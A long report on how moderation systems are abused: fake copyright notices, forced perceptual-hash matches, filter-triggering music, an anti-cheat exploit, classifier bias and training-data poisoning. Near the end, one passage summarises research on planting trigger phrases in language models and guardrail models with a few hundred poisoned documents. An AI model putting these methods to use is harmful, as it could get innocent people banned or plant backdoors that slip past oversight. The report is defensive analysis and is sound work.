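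The two men never answered the lawsuit. Google dropped its original demand for damages when it applied for a default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. On 27 September 2024 the court ruled for Google in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) and issued an injunction against further false notices.

The takedown notices in Google's lawsuit were deliberate abuse. The court never tested the evidence at a trial, but honest copyright owners do not need 65 accounts or the fabricated names described in TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. The judgment probably did little to deter others. Even with the resources of one of the world's largest companies, Google took ten months to get an order against two men outside the United States, who paid nothing. Google also had a financial reason to sue,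 because it and its advertisers had lost revenue. A small shop with the same complaint would have had to find the culprits before it could sue.

The two men reported an average of 1,800 web addresses from each account. A limit on each account would have slowed them down, but they could have created more accounts. Google would have had a better chance of catching them by looking for supposedly unrelated claimants who kept filing claims against the same kind of shop.

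### Backdated copies of news stories

Someone who wants a news story removed can copy it to another website and backdate the copy. They can then accuse the newspaper of plagiarism in a copyright notice that cites the copy as the original.

Shreya Tewari found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to rely on backdated posts in Lumen, a public database of removal requests at Harvard, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). In one case, somebody took over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog and published backdated Russian-language posts about a businessman with alleged links to organised crime. The posts were then used as the basis for a notice against a Ukrainian news organisation's genuine investigation of him. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* reports that Google restored 52,000 links after the Wall Street Journal shared its findings with the company.

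These notices were plainly abusive, since copying an article and backdating it has to be deliberate. Tewari's figure is a count of attempts, some of which may have failed. The 52,000 restored links are better evidence that false notices succeed, because Google had removed those links and then reversed its decisions. Neither figure shows who ordered the notices. The businessman had a motive, but so might an associate, or a reputation firm acting for either of them.

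A search engine can check for backdating because it records when it first visited each page. If it first visited the newspaper's article in March and the supposed January original in June, it should ask for more evidence before removing anything. A search engine may not find a small blog for months, so a late first visit doesn't prove fraud. An archived copy from January, or an email in which the author sent the article to an editor, would settle the matter in the claimant's favour.

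### How a complaint about one page took down itch.io

In December 2024 itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games, went offline for about eight hours. The toy company Funko had hired BrandShield, whose software searches the internet for misuse of its clients' brands. The software flagged one itch.io page as apparently phishing, or impersonating a company to steal people's details. BrandShield then complained to both itch.io and iwantmyname, the company through which itch.io had registered its domain name.

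Itch.io removed the page and emailed the registrar, but the message apparently went unread, according to TechPowerUp. The registrar then disabled the whole domain. It restored the site on the morning of 9 December, after someone dealt with itch.io's messages.

The companies disagreed about who was to blame. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*, itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, called the complaint "a bogus phishing report", while Funko and BrandShield blamed the registrar and said they had asked for only one page to be removed. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* accepts that this may be true but points out that it doesn't explain why the complaint alleged "fraud and phishing", neither of which seemed to apply.

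The outage was most likely an error. Funko had nothing obvious to gain from taking a games marketplace offline, and it quickly contacted itch.io to help fix the problem. BrandShield's decision to allege phishing is harder to excuse, because registrars treat phishing as urgent. A copyright notice to itch.io would have concerned one page and given its creator the right to send a counter-notice. BrandShield instead complained to the registrar, which could only switch off the entire site.

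A registrar should therefore disable a domain only if the whole site appears fraudulent or its operator has failed to respond. It should also check for a reply immediately before it acts. In this case, that check would have taken a minute and prevented the outage.

### Newer rules in the United States and the EU

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

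The EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content, from counterfeit goods to threats. Anyone can send a notice, but they must explain why the material is illegal and where it is.

| | US section 512 | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Copyright | Non-consensual intimate images | Any illegal content |
| Time to act | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours |
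| The poster's remedy | Counter-notice | None in the Act | Statement of reasons and a right to appeal |
| Sanction for false notices | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | None in the Act | Platforms must suspend frequent offenders |

The Take It Down Act has the weakest safeguards against false notices. A removal request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement of the sender's good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The sender does not have to swear to any of this under penalty of perjury. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from liability.

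These rules give a platform a strong incentive to comply even with requests it doubts. If it sees only a 1% chance that a request is genuine and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would fine it for refusing, the expected penalty is about $530, while removing one user's photograph costs almost nothing. Fines are much less certain in practice than this example assumes, and the duty applies only to valid requests, but a small website may not want to risk a fine by refusing.

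Early enforcement consisted of warning letters and a complaints website, according to Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The FTC (2026) announced that the website accepts complaints about platforms that fail to remove images or have no process for removal requests. Someone whose lawful photograph was removed because of a false request has no equivalent place to complain, so the agency is likely to hear much more about failures to remove images than about wrongful removals.

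A platform can still check within 48 hours whether a picture is intimate. A reviewer can see this in seconds, though the platform usually can't tell whether the person shown consented to its publication. This check would stop a politician from using the Act to remove an embarrassing photograph of himself at a party. If the picture is intimate, the platform should hide it first and investigate afterwards, since every hour online can harm the victim. It should also check supposed copies before removing them, because attackers can make some matching systems treat different files as the same.

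Hosts in the EU have more freedom to reject a doubtful claim. Under the Digital Services Act, a notice exposes a host to liability only if it would let a diligent host recognise the material as illegal without a detailed legal examination. A notice that cites a backdated copy of a news story might still pass that test, because the copy is meant to make the infringement look obvious.

The Act also creates trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and accuracy. Platforms must handle their notices first but don't have to agree with them. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can withdraw the status.

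When ordinary complainants frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It has to consider how many notices were unfounded, their share of the total, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, the sender's intent. Platforms run by small companies are exempt. The rule works best against people who use their own names. The two men in the Google case, for example, had 65 accounts and could have moved to another whenever a platform suspended one.

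Large platforms must publish moderation reports twice a year, which auditors can use as a starting point. Google publishes them for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube.

### The case for fast, automated removal

Rights holders have good reasons to resist slower procedures. Someone can upload a new film to YouTube in minutes, and the copy can attract most of its viewers within days. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that more than 200,000 people watched an illegal copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* around the time of its release in May 2025. Not all of them would have bought tickets, but it would be unreasonable to expect Disney to wait two weeks for YouTube to make a decision.

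The volume of piracy also makes it impossible to review every link by hand. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, counted 5.25 billion web addresses reported to Google Search between January and late November 2026. Since May, about 16 million had arrived each day. To spend ten seconds on each, Google would need more than 5,600 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

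Most of these notices are probably valid. Three of the most-reported domains belonged to the pirate library Anna's Archive, and Google removed at least 90% of the reported links to each. A publisher facing such a site can't realistically list its books one at a time. Google has said that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid requests.

Dominic Young, who runs the payments company Axate, told Waugh that the current system already puts too much work on rights holders. They have to search the whole internet for copies, and can usually hope only for removal, not compensation. Requiring a lawyer's letter for every pirated book would make this worse, and would hurt independent photographers and musicians more than film studios, which can afford the lawyers.

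### What a host can do

A host can protect most targets of false notices without delaying notices from large, reliable senders. The few notices that need more attention usually come from a new or unknown claimant and concern an established website, a competitor's shop or critical journalism.

The notice against Press Gazette alleged that its story was copied from a Reddit post, but the post was about an entirely different subject. Software could have compared the two texts and found nothing in common. This is the simplest check available, and hosts should run it before removing anything. It fails against backdating, where the attacker supplies a real copy of the article with a false earlier date, so hosts should also compare when each version first appeared.

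Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that it was "bonkers" not to check claimants' identities or the legitimacy of their claims. Identity checks would make it harder to file claims in the name of an invented company, and would give victims someone to sue. But they would also deter some honest claimants, such as artists who work under pseudonyms. Checking a claimant's history is less intrusive. YouTube treats a record of complete and valid requests as the main sign that someone should get access to its more powerful tools.

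In the second half of 2023, YouTube found abuse in 6.2% of requests made through its public form, under 1% of those made through a tool with more limited access, and 0.00% of those made through its form for large companies. Part of the difference may arise because reviewers check trusted senders less closely and so miss more of their false claims. A host should therefore check a random sample of trusted senders' notices as carefully as it checks notices from senders it doesn't know.

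Confirming who owns a work does not settle every case either. Nicaraguan news outlets received copyright complaints for publishing speeches by President Daniel Ortega. Even if the complainant owned the recordings, the outlets may have had a right to use them in their reporting. In such cases, YouTube sometimes asks claimants to confirm that they have considered fair use, and leaves the video up if they don't answer adequately.

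**Sworn statements and deposits.** US notices already contain a statement under penalty of perjury, which clearly doesn't deter anonymous senders. A deposit that is lost after a false claim would penalize them without anyone having to find or prosecute them. But a deposit on every link would be too expensive for legitimate senders. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, used to report about 280 million links a month, so a deposit of €1 per link would tie up €280 million.

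A deposit for each new account would be much cheaper, but on its own it would do little to deter large-scale fraud. Deposits of €100 on the 65 accounts in the Google case would have put €6,500 at risk, or less than six cents for each web address attacked. The host would also have to limit how many links a new account can report before a person reviews its claims. With a limit of 20, attacking the same 117,000 addresses would take 5,850 accounts and €585,000 in deposits.

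US hosts can't safely require a deposit for an ordinary legal notice, because section 512 lists what a notice must contain and doesn't include payment. They could require one for optional tools such as Content ID. For legal notices, they can still send any notices above the limit to a human reviewer.

A host could give the target a day to reply before it acts on a notice from an unknown sender. This would help a newspaper with staff on duty more than a hobbyist who checks her email once a week. It also carries some legal risk in the US because a court might decide that a day's delay was not "expeditious". YouTube offers a more cautious version for some disputed Content ID claims. The claimant can schedule a removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to avoid a strike by withdrawing her appeal or deleting the video, but doesn't protect the video itself.

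Restoring material sooner would often be more useful. A host that discovers a notice was fraudulent can put the material back at once instead of waiting 10 to 14 business days. It takes a legal risk only if the claim turns out to be genuine.

Google did not notify Press Gazette about either of its removals. Press Gazette learned of them from search specialists who were following the story. Website owners can't challenge removals they don't know about. Google recommends that owners register with its Search Console service to speed up their appeals, but it could also notify them through the contact address on their website.

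Publishing notices lets outsiders find patterns that individual victims can't see. Tewari could identify the backdating campaign only because Lumen held millions of notices from many senders. Google publishes the requests it receives, while Meta does not, according to Radsch. Similar campaigns on Facebook would therefore be harder to find. Publication also carries risks, because a notice may contain a private person's address or serve as a directory of pirated films. A host can reduce these risks by removing personal details and shortening the links. For requests about intimate images, it should publish only totals, since even a redacted notice could help people find the images.

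## Inputs that make classifiers and matching systems flag innocent material

Reports and legal notices depend on someone complaining about a post. An attacker can also get innocent material flagged without complaining, by altering what the moderation software examines or by corrupting the examples it learns from. Researchers have done both in the laboratory, using a good deal of mathematics. Two real cases involved much simpler methods. In one, police officers used pop songs, and in the other, a hacker got video game players banned.

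### How different pictures come to match

Services use Microsoft's PhotoDNA to find known illegal pictures, mainly images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft keeps the design secret, but *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) summarises what outsiders have worked out. The software shrinks a picture to 26 pixels on each side, removes the colour and divides the result into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it records how sharply the brightness changes in four directions, which gives a fingerprint of 144 numbers. Facebook's PDQ, whose design is public, turns a picture into a 256-bit fingerprint.

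Two fingerprints a and b match if

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ| ≤ T,

where T is a threshold that the service chooses. For PDQ, the sum is simply the number of bits that differ. (PhotoDNA's real formula is secret, so researchers assume this one.) A threshold of zero would miss many resized or recompressed copies, while a high one also catches pictures that have nothing to do with the banned one.

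Some different pictures must share a fingerprint, because there are far more possible pictures than fingerprints, but this seldom happens by chance. When Prokos and colleagues compared 157 photographs of different things, the closest two still differed in 92 of the 256 bits of their PDQ fingerprints. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) cites people who did find chance matches among ordinary public images.

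An attacker can deliberately create a false match by making many small changes to an innocent picture and keeping those that bring its fingerprint closer to a banned picture's. The fingerprint leaves out most of a picture's detail, so the altered version can match the banned picture and still look like the original to a person.

### Forced matches in the laboratory

Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 to check photographs for child abuse material before phones uploaded them to iCloud, and later abandoned the plan. The software used a neural network to reduce each picture to a 96-bit fingerprint. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and built a stand-in for the secret database from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They altered about 10,000 other images and gave 91% of them exactly the same fingerprint as one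 of the dog photographs. Most of the altered images had patches of odd colour, which were often hard to notice.

For each image, Struppek and colleagues targeted the dog fingerprint that was already closest. An attacker who knew only one or two banned fingerprints would have fewer targets to choose from and would probably fail more often.

PhotoDNA and PDQ are harder to attack because they don't contain a neural network that an attacker could use to work out directly which changes to an image will help. Prokos and colleagues instead tried small random changes and measured the effect of each. One of their altered pictures showed a kayak but matched a picture of a toilet bowl. For PDQ, they matched all 30 test pairs, in about six minutes a pair. For PhotoDNA, which took about four hours a pair, the paper reports 17 successes out of 30 in one place and rates of 83% to 90% in a table comparing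 versions of the attack.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the newest of these results in *Atkscopes*. They chose the scale of their changes to suit each system. For PDQ, for example, each change affected the whole picture instead of a single pixel. They succeeded on all 50 pairs of images they used for each of PhotoDNA, PDQ and the open-source system pHash. Producing a PhotoDNA match took half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor, but altered the picture more than twice as much as the older method did.

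| Experiment | System | Threshold | Forced matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | 0 of 96 bits | 91% of about 10,000 |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 1,800 | 57% to 90% of 30 |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | 90 of 256 bits | 30 of 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 3,855 | 50 of 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PDQ | 92 of 256 bits | 50 of 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuralHash | 17 of 96 bits | 46 to 49 of 50 |

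These success rates depend heavily on the thresholds, most of which the researchers chose using the same 157 photographs. A PDQ threshold of 90 is probably too loose for any large service. If unrelated fingerprints were random, around one pair in a million would differ in 90 bits or fewer, so a service with a million banned fingerprints would flag a large share of innocent uploads. Meta's published code for PDQ treats a difference of up to 31 bits as a confident match. Prokos and colleagues could get below 31 bits, and could even produce an identical fingerprint, but the pictures became very noisy. A PDQ attack that works on a real service may therefore leave damage the target can see.

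PhotoDNA did worse at strict thresholds. In one example the researchers reduced the distance to 342, far below their threshold of 1,800, while only slightly degrading the picture. Nobody outside the services knows what threshold they use. The two teams estimated sensible thresholds of 1,800 and 3,855, which are surprisingly far apart given that both teams used leaked copies of the same software.

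### What an attacker would still need

Suppose the knife shop's competitor wanted to get the shop's owner accused of storing child abuse images. He would first need the fingerprint of a picture in the database, which the organisations that run such databases share only under confidentiality agreements. Struppek and colleagues point out that he could calculate fingerprints from his own collection of abuse images, but possessing such a collection is a far more serious crime than anything he could hope to frame the shop for. Other kinds of banned pictures, such as terrorist propaganda, are easier to find.

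An attacker could easily get the fingerprinting software, since PDQ and pHash are public and outsiders have extracted the other two. But he would also have to get the target to post or store his picture, perhaps by sending her something she would want to share, and the picture would have to keep its false fingerprint after any resizing. Anyone at the service who reviewed the match would then have to miss that the picture was harmless. The experiments did not test these steps, and nobody seems to have documented a forced match that got a real person banned.

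Prokos and colleagues describe another version in which the victim's picture needs no alteration. The attacker alters an illegal picture until its fingerprint matches that of an innocent one, such as a campaign poster, then submits the illegal picture to the database. The operators have every reason to add it because it is plainly illegal. Once they do, anyone who posts the campaign poster triggers a match. To prevent this, operators could compare each new fingerprint with those of a large collection of news photographs, memes and political images before accepting it.

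A false match can do lasting harm even if someone later corrects it. Prokos and colleagues note that providers often ban users they have reported for abuse images, even when the police later decide the material was innocent.

### Police officers who played pop songs

In 2021 an Alameda County sheriff's officer started playing a Taylor Swift song while somebody was filming him. When an activist asked why, he replied, "I'm playing my music so that you can't post on YouTube" (Common Dreams, 2021). He hoped YouTube's matching system would recognise the song and block the video. It didn't, and nearly 200,000 people had watched the video within days.

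Other officers in California tried the same thing. Techdirt's *Officer Claims Sheriff's Office Told Him To Play Copyrighted Music* (2021) describes several agencies and an officer who said he was following instructions. In Beverly Hills, a sergeant played music to a man who was live-streaming him. The police department said its command staff had not recommended the practice, according to a VICE report quoted in Slashdot's *Cops Are Playing Music While Citizens Are Filming To Trigger Copyright Filters*. In Santa Ana in April 2022, an officer played Disney songs at the scene of a suspected car theft, according to Reason's *Police Play Disney Songs To Keep Citizen Recordings Off YouTube*. A city councilman who lived nearby made him stop. The officer apologised, and the police chief said the department was looking into it, according to Hypebot's *Police are still playing copyrighted music so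 they can't be recorded*.

The officers' intentions are unusually clear, since one of them stated his on camera. It is much less clear how often the trick works, because the public mostly hears about recordings that stayed up, not those that disappeared. Techdirt suggests that officers may also want copyright strikes to close accounts, but a Content ID match does not lead to a strike, and rights holders usually take the advertising income and leave the video up. A live stream is more vulnerable because nobody can restore the minutes viewers miss when it is blocked.

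A more accurate matching system would still flag a recording with a song in the background, because the song really is there. The service has to change what it does after a match. It could mute the song, or send the video to a reviewer if the music is faint and people are talking over it. Muting may also remove the conversation that made the recording worth posting.

### A flaw that banned innocent players

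Ricochet, the anti-cheat software in the Call of Duty games, has banned hundreds of thousands of accounts for cheating, according to PC Gamer. In October 2024 Activision, the games' publisher, said it had fixed a flaw that someone had used to get innocent players banned.

The anti-cheat system Ricochet searched players' computers for traces of cheating tools, and it counted certain pieces of text as traces. A hacker called Vizor realised he could make such text appear on other people's computers. He tested the idea on himself and was promptly banned. He then automated the attack so it continued while he was on holiday, according to PC Gamer's *'I had my fun' says hacker*, which draws on his interview with TechCrunch. He stopped only when another hacker made the flaw public.

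Activision said that the flaw affected "a small number of legitimate player accounts" and that it had restored all of them, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Threat actor says 'thousands' of Call of Duty players banned* (2024). Vizor said he had banned "thousands upon thousands" of players, and people replying to Activision's announcement complained that they were still locked out. Activision has the records but has reason to play down the damage, and Vizor has reason to exaggerate it and no records that anyone can check. Both descriptions of the number banned could be true. If Ricochet had banned 300,000 accounts in all, 3,000 innocent ones would be only 1% of them, even though 3,000 people would have lost a game they paid for.

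Vizor also said he could have continued for years without anyone noticing if he had avoided famous players. That is plausible, because cheaters often deny cheating, and a company that hears the same denial every day tends to ignore it. Activision could have looked for players who were banned over one piece of text and showed no sign of unusual play. A service should not permanently ban anyone over a trace that another user can create. It should require evidence that only the account holder could have produced, such as evidence that a cheating program ran.

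### Biases that show attackers what to report

An attacker often needs no special input, because classifiers already make predictable mistakes. A classifier learns which words tend to appear in posts that break the rules. If a slur appears mostly in abuse, the word will raise a post's score even when the speaker belongs to the group it insults and uses it affectionately.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned the bias from the people who labelled their training data. *HateCheck* (Röttger et al., 2021) tested classifiers on reclaimed slurs and on posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and the classifiers often flagged both as hateful. Newer language models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a service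 should test a model for them in each dialect and language before relying on it.

Even without a deliberate attack, a modest classifier bias can have a large effect once strikes accumulate. Suppose a service wrongly removes 0.5% of most people's innocent posts, but 1% of those written in a dialect its classifier handles badly. If the mistakes are independent, someone who writes 100 innocent posts has a 1.4% chance of at least three wrongful strikes at the lower rate and a 7.9% chance at the higher rate. Doubling the error rate makes at least three strikes more than five times as likely.

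An attacker can then search the account for the posts that the service is most likely to misjudge and report only those. If he finds ten that each have a 20% chance of wrongful removal, the chance of at least three strikes rises to 32%. He doesn't need to understand the classifier, because he can see which kinds of post have disappeared from similar accounts. The Instagram page about insulting Arabic words, which lost a post after only three reports, was an easy target for this reason.

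The service can reduce the bias at its source by telling reviewers more about each post, such as its likely dialect. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, people who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Giving reviewers this information should improve both their immediate decisions and the labels the classifier later learns from.

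### Corrupting the training data

A false report that a reviewer wrongly upholds can become a training example, as with the knife photograph. The wrong label stays if the owner never appeals, and even if she wins an appeal, the service can correct the label only if someone has connected the appeals system to the training data.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how much damage bad examples could do to SpamBayes, an email filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Leaving out a correction for rare words, it gives each word the score

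s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. It then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message and files it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

The researchers used a public collection of 92,189 emails. In their broad attack, they sent the filter spam full of ordinary words so that it would associate those words with spam. They added 101 of these messages to a training set of 10,000, each containing up to 90,000 common words taken from internet discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate email, which would make most people switch it off. The attack messages made up only 1% of the total but were very long. When they made up 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other email combined, so a simple length limit would have made the attack much harder.

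A more selective attack blocks a single message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. Suppose the rival's name appears in 20 of the customer's 2,500 legitimate emails and in none of her 2,500 spam messages, so its spam score is 0. If the contractor sends 100 spam messages containing the name, the share of spam that contains it rises to 100/2,600, the share of legitimate email stays at 20/2,500, and the score rises to 0.83. Once enough words in the bid have high scores, the filter hides it. The customer assumes that the rival never bid, while the rival takes the customer's silence as a lack of interest.

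To test this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 other messages, half of them spam. Using 300 attack messages that included only 30% of the words in the target email, they changed how the filter classified 12 of the 20 targets (60%). They describe 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but it is 6% of 5,000. With 100 attack messages and half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because 20 targets is a small sample.

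The attack messages were spam, and the filter's users labelled them correctly. Someone could try the same thing on a social network by posting real violations that mention a journalist's name or a protest slogan, and reviewers would label those correctly too. Checking labels more carefully doesn't help against this attack, only against false reports that reviewers wrongly uphold.

Language models learn from far more text, but Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this protects them much less than expected. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.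 In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative wherever it appeared. This resembles the attack on the rival's bid, with a person's name as the phrase.

Neither experiment used moderation decisions. In the gibberish experiment, the chosen phrase did not occur in ordinary text, so the model had no clean examples to offset the poisoned ones. A journalist's name would normally appear in many posts that reviewers had approved, which should make it harder to poison. The name of a small shop or a new protest group would have much less protection. Meta has trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions, so a few hundred wrong decisions about the same small group could affect those models, and a service of Meta's size would struggle to notice them. Attackers can also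 poison the guardrail models that check other AI systems.

### How well the defences work

Struppek and colleagues suggest running a second fingerprinting system on the service's own computers, where an attacker cannot examine it. An innocent picture altered to match a banned one in the first system would very rarely match it in an unrelated second system. The second system must be secret or work quite differently, because an attacker with copies of both can alter a picture until it fools both. Requiring a match in both systems will also make the service miss more real violations. If each system catches 95% of altered copies of banned pictures and their misses are independent, only about 90% will match in both.

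The most reliable remedy for a forced match is to have a person look at the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) recommends manual review of possible matches because of chance collisions and attacks. The report comes from Microsoft, which helped to invent PhotoDNA and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. A reviewer can see within seconds that a picture of a kayak is harmless. But someone who has just been told that a picture matches known abuse material may trust the match, particularly at the end of a long shift. A service can test for this by occasionally adding harmless pictures with false matches to the queue and counting how many of those matches reviewers uphold.

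Human review is difficult when messages are encrypted, because the service is not supposed to be able to read them. Apple planned to let its reviewers see low-resolution copies once an account had accumulated enough matches. That would have protected people from a single planted picture, but an attacker could have sent several. On any service, staff who review real matches have to look at images of child abuse. A classifier that describes the image without using fingerprints could spare them some of this, and attackers would have to fool it as well as the fingerprint matching.

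Keeping the threshold secret achieves less. An attacker can estimate it from public photographs, as both teams did, or aim for a fingerprint well inside any plausible threshold. Secrecy also stops outside auditors from checking whether the threshold is too loose. Microsoft kept all of PhotoDNA confidential, but a working copy leaked.

It makes more sense to protect the list of banned fingerprints, since an attacker needs a banned fingerprint to make an innocent image match it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes a system that keeps stored fingerprints encrypted even during comparison, and concludes that this makes forced matches impossible. That conclusion is too strong for moderation, because anyone who has a banned picture and the fingerprinting software can calculate the picture's fingerprint. A secret list also needs an independent body to check that nobody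 has added lawful material, as Struppek and colleagues recommend.

Some researchers would rather improve the fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing them on features that are harder to disturb, choosing features at random, or using software to detect altered pictures before the comparison, but *Atkscopes* does not report tests of these ideas. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a way to strengthen neural fingerprints without retraining the network. Its aim is to stop people from disguising banned images, so the same change may not protect innocent users.

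To protect the training data, Nelson and colleagues measured the harm each new message did by training small filters with and without it and comparing how many legitimate emails each filter got right. This test caught every message in the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed completely against the selective attack, because the rival's bid was not among the emails used for the comparison. They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds automatically. This kept legitimate email out of the spam folder, but the filter marked nearly all the real spam as "unsure".

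That failure suggests that a service's own test set should contain innocent posts of the kinds attackers target, including posts by journalists, exiles and minority groups, as well as harmless material that someone has deliberately made to look like a violation. Examples are a protest video with a pop song in the background, a news report that quotes a terrorist, a holiday photograph altered to match a banned one, and a kitchen knife with a price on it. The service should keep these out of the training data and test every new version of its software on them. If a new version flags more of them than the old one did, the service should find out why before releasing it.

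Such a test set has to be fairly large. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 posts, the service can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar posts is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the service would need 3,000 posts of each kind, again with no mistakes. It can collect many of these posts from successful appeals, which also keeps the set up to date with attackers' methods. Appeals will miss posts from people who never appealed, so the service should also add a random sample of removals that it has rechecked.

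## Penalties, appeals and getting an account back

The knife shop can survive the loss of one photograph, but perhaps not the strikes that come with losing several.

### How a few mistakes close an account

Suppose a service closes a shop's account after five strikes, and each false complaint from a competitor has an independent 5% chance of producing one. The competitor then needs an average of 5/0.05 = 100 complaints to close the account. If the shop appeals every strike and the service reverses 80% of them, only 1% of complaints leave a lasting strike, and the average rises to 5/0.01 = 500. If the shop appeals only half its strikes, the average is about 167.

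Appeals help even more when strikes expire. If a strike lasts a year and the competitor can send 100 complaints in that time, the shop has a 56% chance of collecting five strikes without appeals, but about a 0.3% chance if it appeals every strike. This assumes the service settles each appeal before the next strike arrives. If the competitor sends all 100 complaints in a week and appeals take a month, the chance of closure returns to 56%. A service can prevent this by not counting a strike while an appeal against it is pending.

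Mistakes also come in clusters. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). A bug like that could give one seller five strikes in an afternoon. The service should cancel such strikes itself when it finds the bug, since many account owners will never appeal.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes Meta's rules on strikes. Strikes expire after a year, and most violations bring no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. The 90-day limit makes searching a target's old posts less useful to an attacker, but the limit for more severe violations is four years. Meta closes an account when it reaches a set number of ordinary strikes or a separate number of severe ones.

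Meta can also disable an account for a single violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. The Board calls this "one and done". In the example above, an attacker would do better by accusing the target of such a violation if the accusation had more than a 1% chance of succeeding.

When a service bans one account, it can also close the owner's other accounts, because banned harassers often carry on from a second one. But in 2025 Meta took down the Facebook and Instagram accounts of a children's gym in Santa Barbara, along with a personal account and one for the owner's dog. The accounts were restored only after a television station intervened, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025). If each of three accounts has a 1% chance of a wrongful ban in a year, and a ban on one closes them all, the risk to each account is almost 3%.

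### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board cannot hear users' appeals against account bans. It was able to make its first decision on a ban, published on 4 June 2026, because Meta asked it to.

In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta acted on those threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Oversight Board agreed with the ban but found faults in Meta's procedures that could seriously harm an innocent account owner.

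Some of the published rules contradict each other. One Meta page says users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, while another says ten strikes.

Instagram also has very few penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. Meta had restricted the banned account in this way ten times, and the violations continued. The Board suggests making an account read-only for a set period instead. This would also give people with false strikes time to contest them before losing the account.

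The Board found that Meta had no clear framework for deciding when to ban someone for the most serious violations. Reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which are so broad that two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts.

More than 750 people and organisations sent the Oversight Board comments that met its terms. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts before Meta banned them, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. A researcher's comment to the Board (2026) describes appeal buttons that did not work and identity documents that Meta refused to accept. The commenters chose to write in, and the Board did not check their claims, so the comments can't show how common these problems are. Board member Michael McConnell nonetheless wrote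 that banned users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same inputs through the same automated process. It wants services to let owners explain in writing why a decision was wrong, and to prioritize human review in borderline cases, particularly when a single violation can end an account. In the strike example, if the model that decides appeals repeats its original mistake 95% of the time, the competitor needs only about 105 complaints to close the shop's account, instead of 500.

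Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued general principles but no formal recommendations. It expects to make those in later account cases.

### Appeals answered by software

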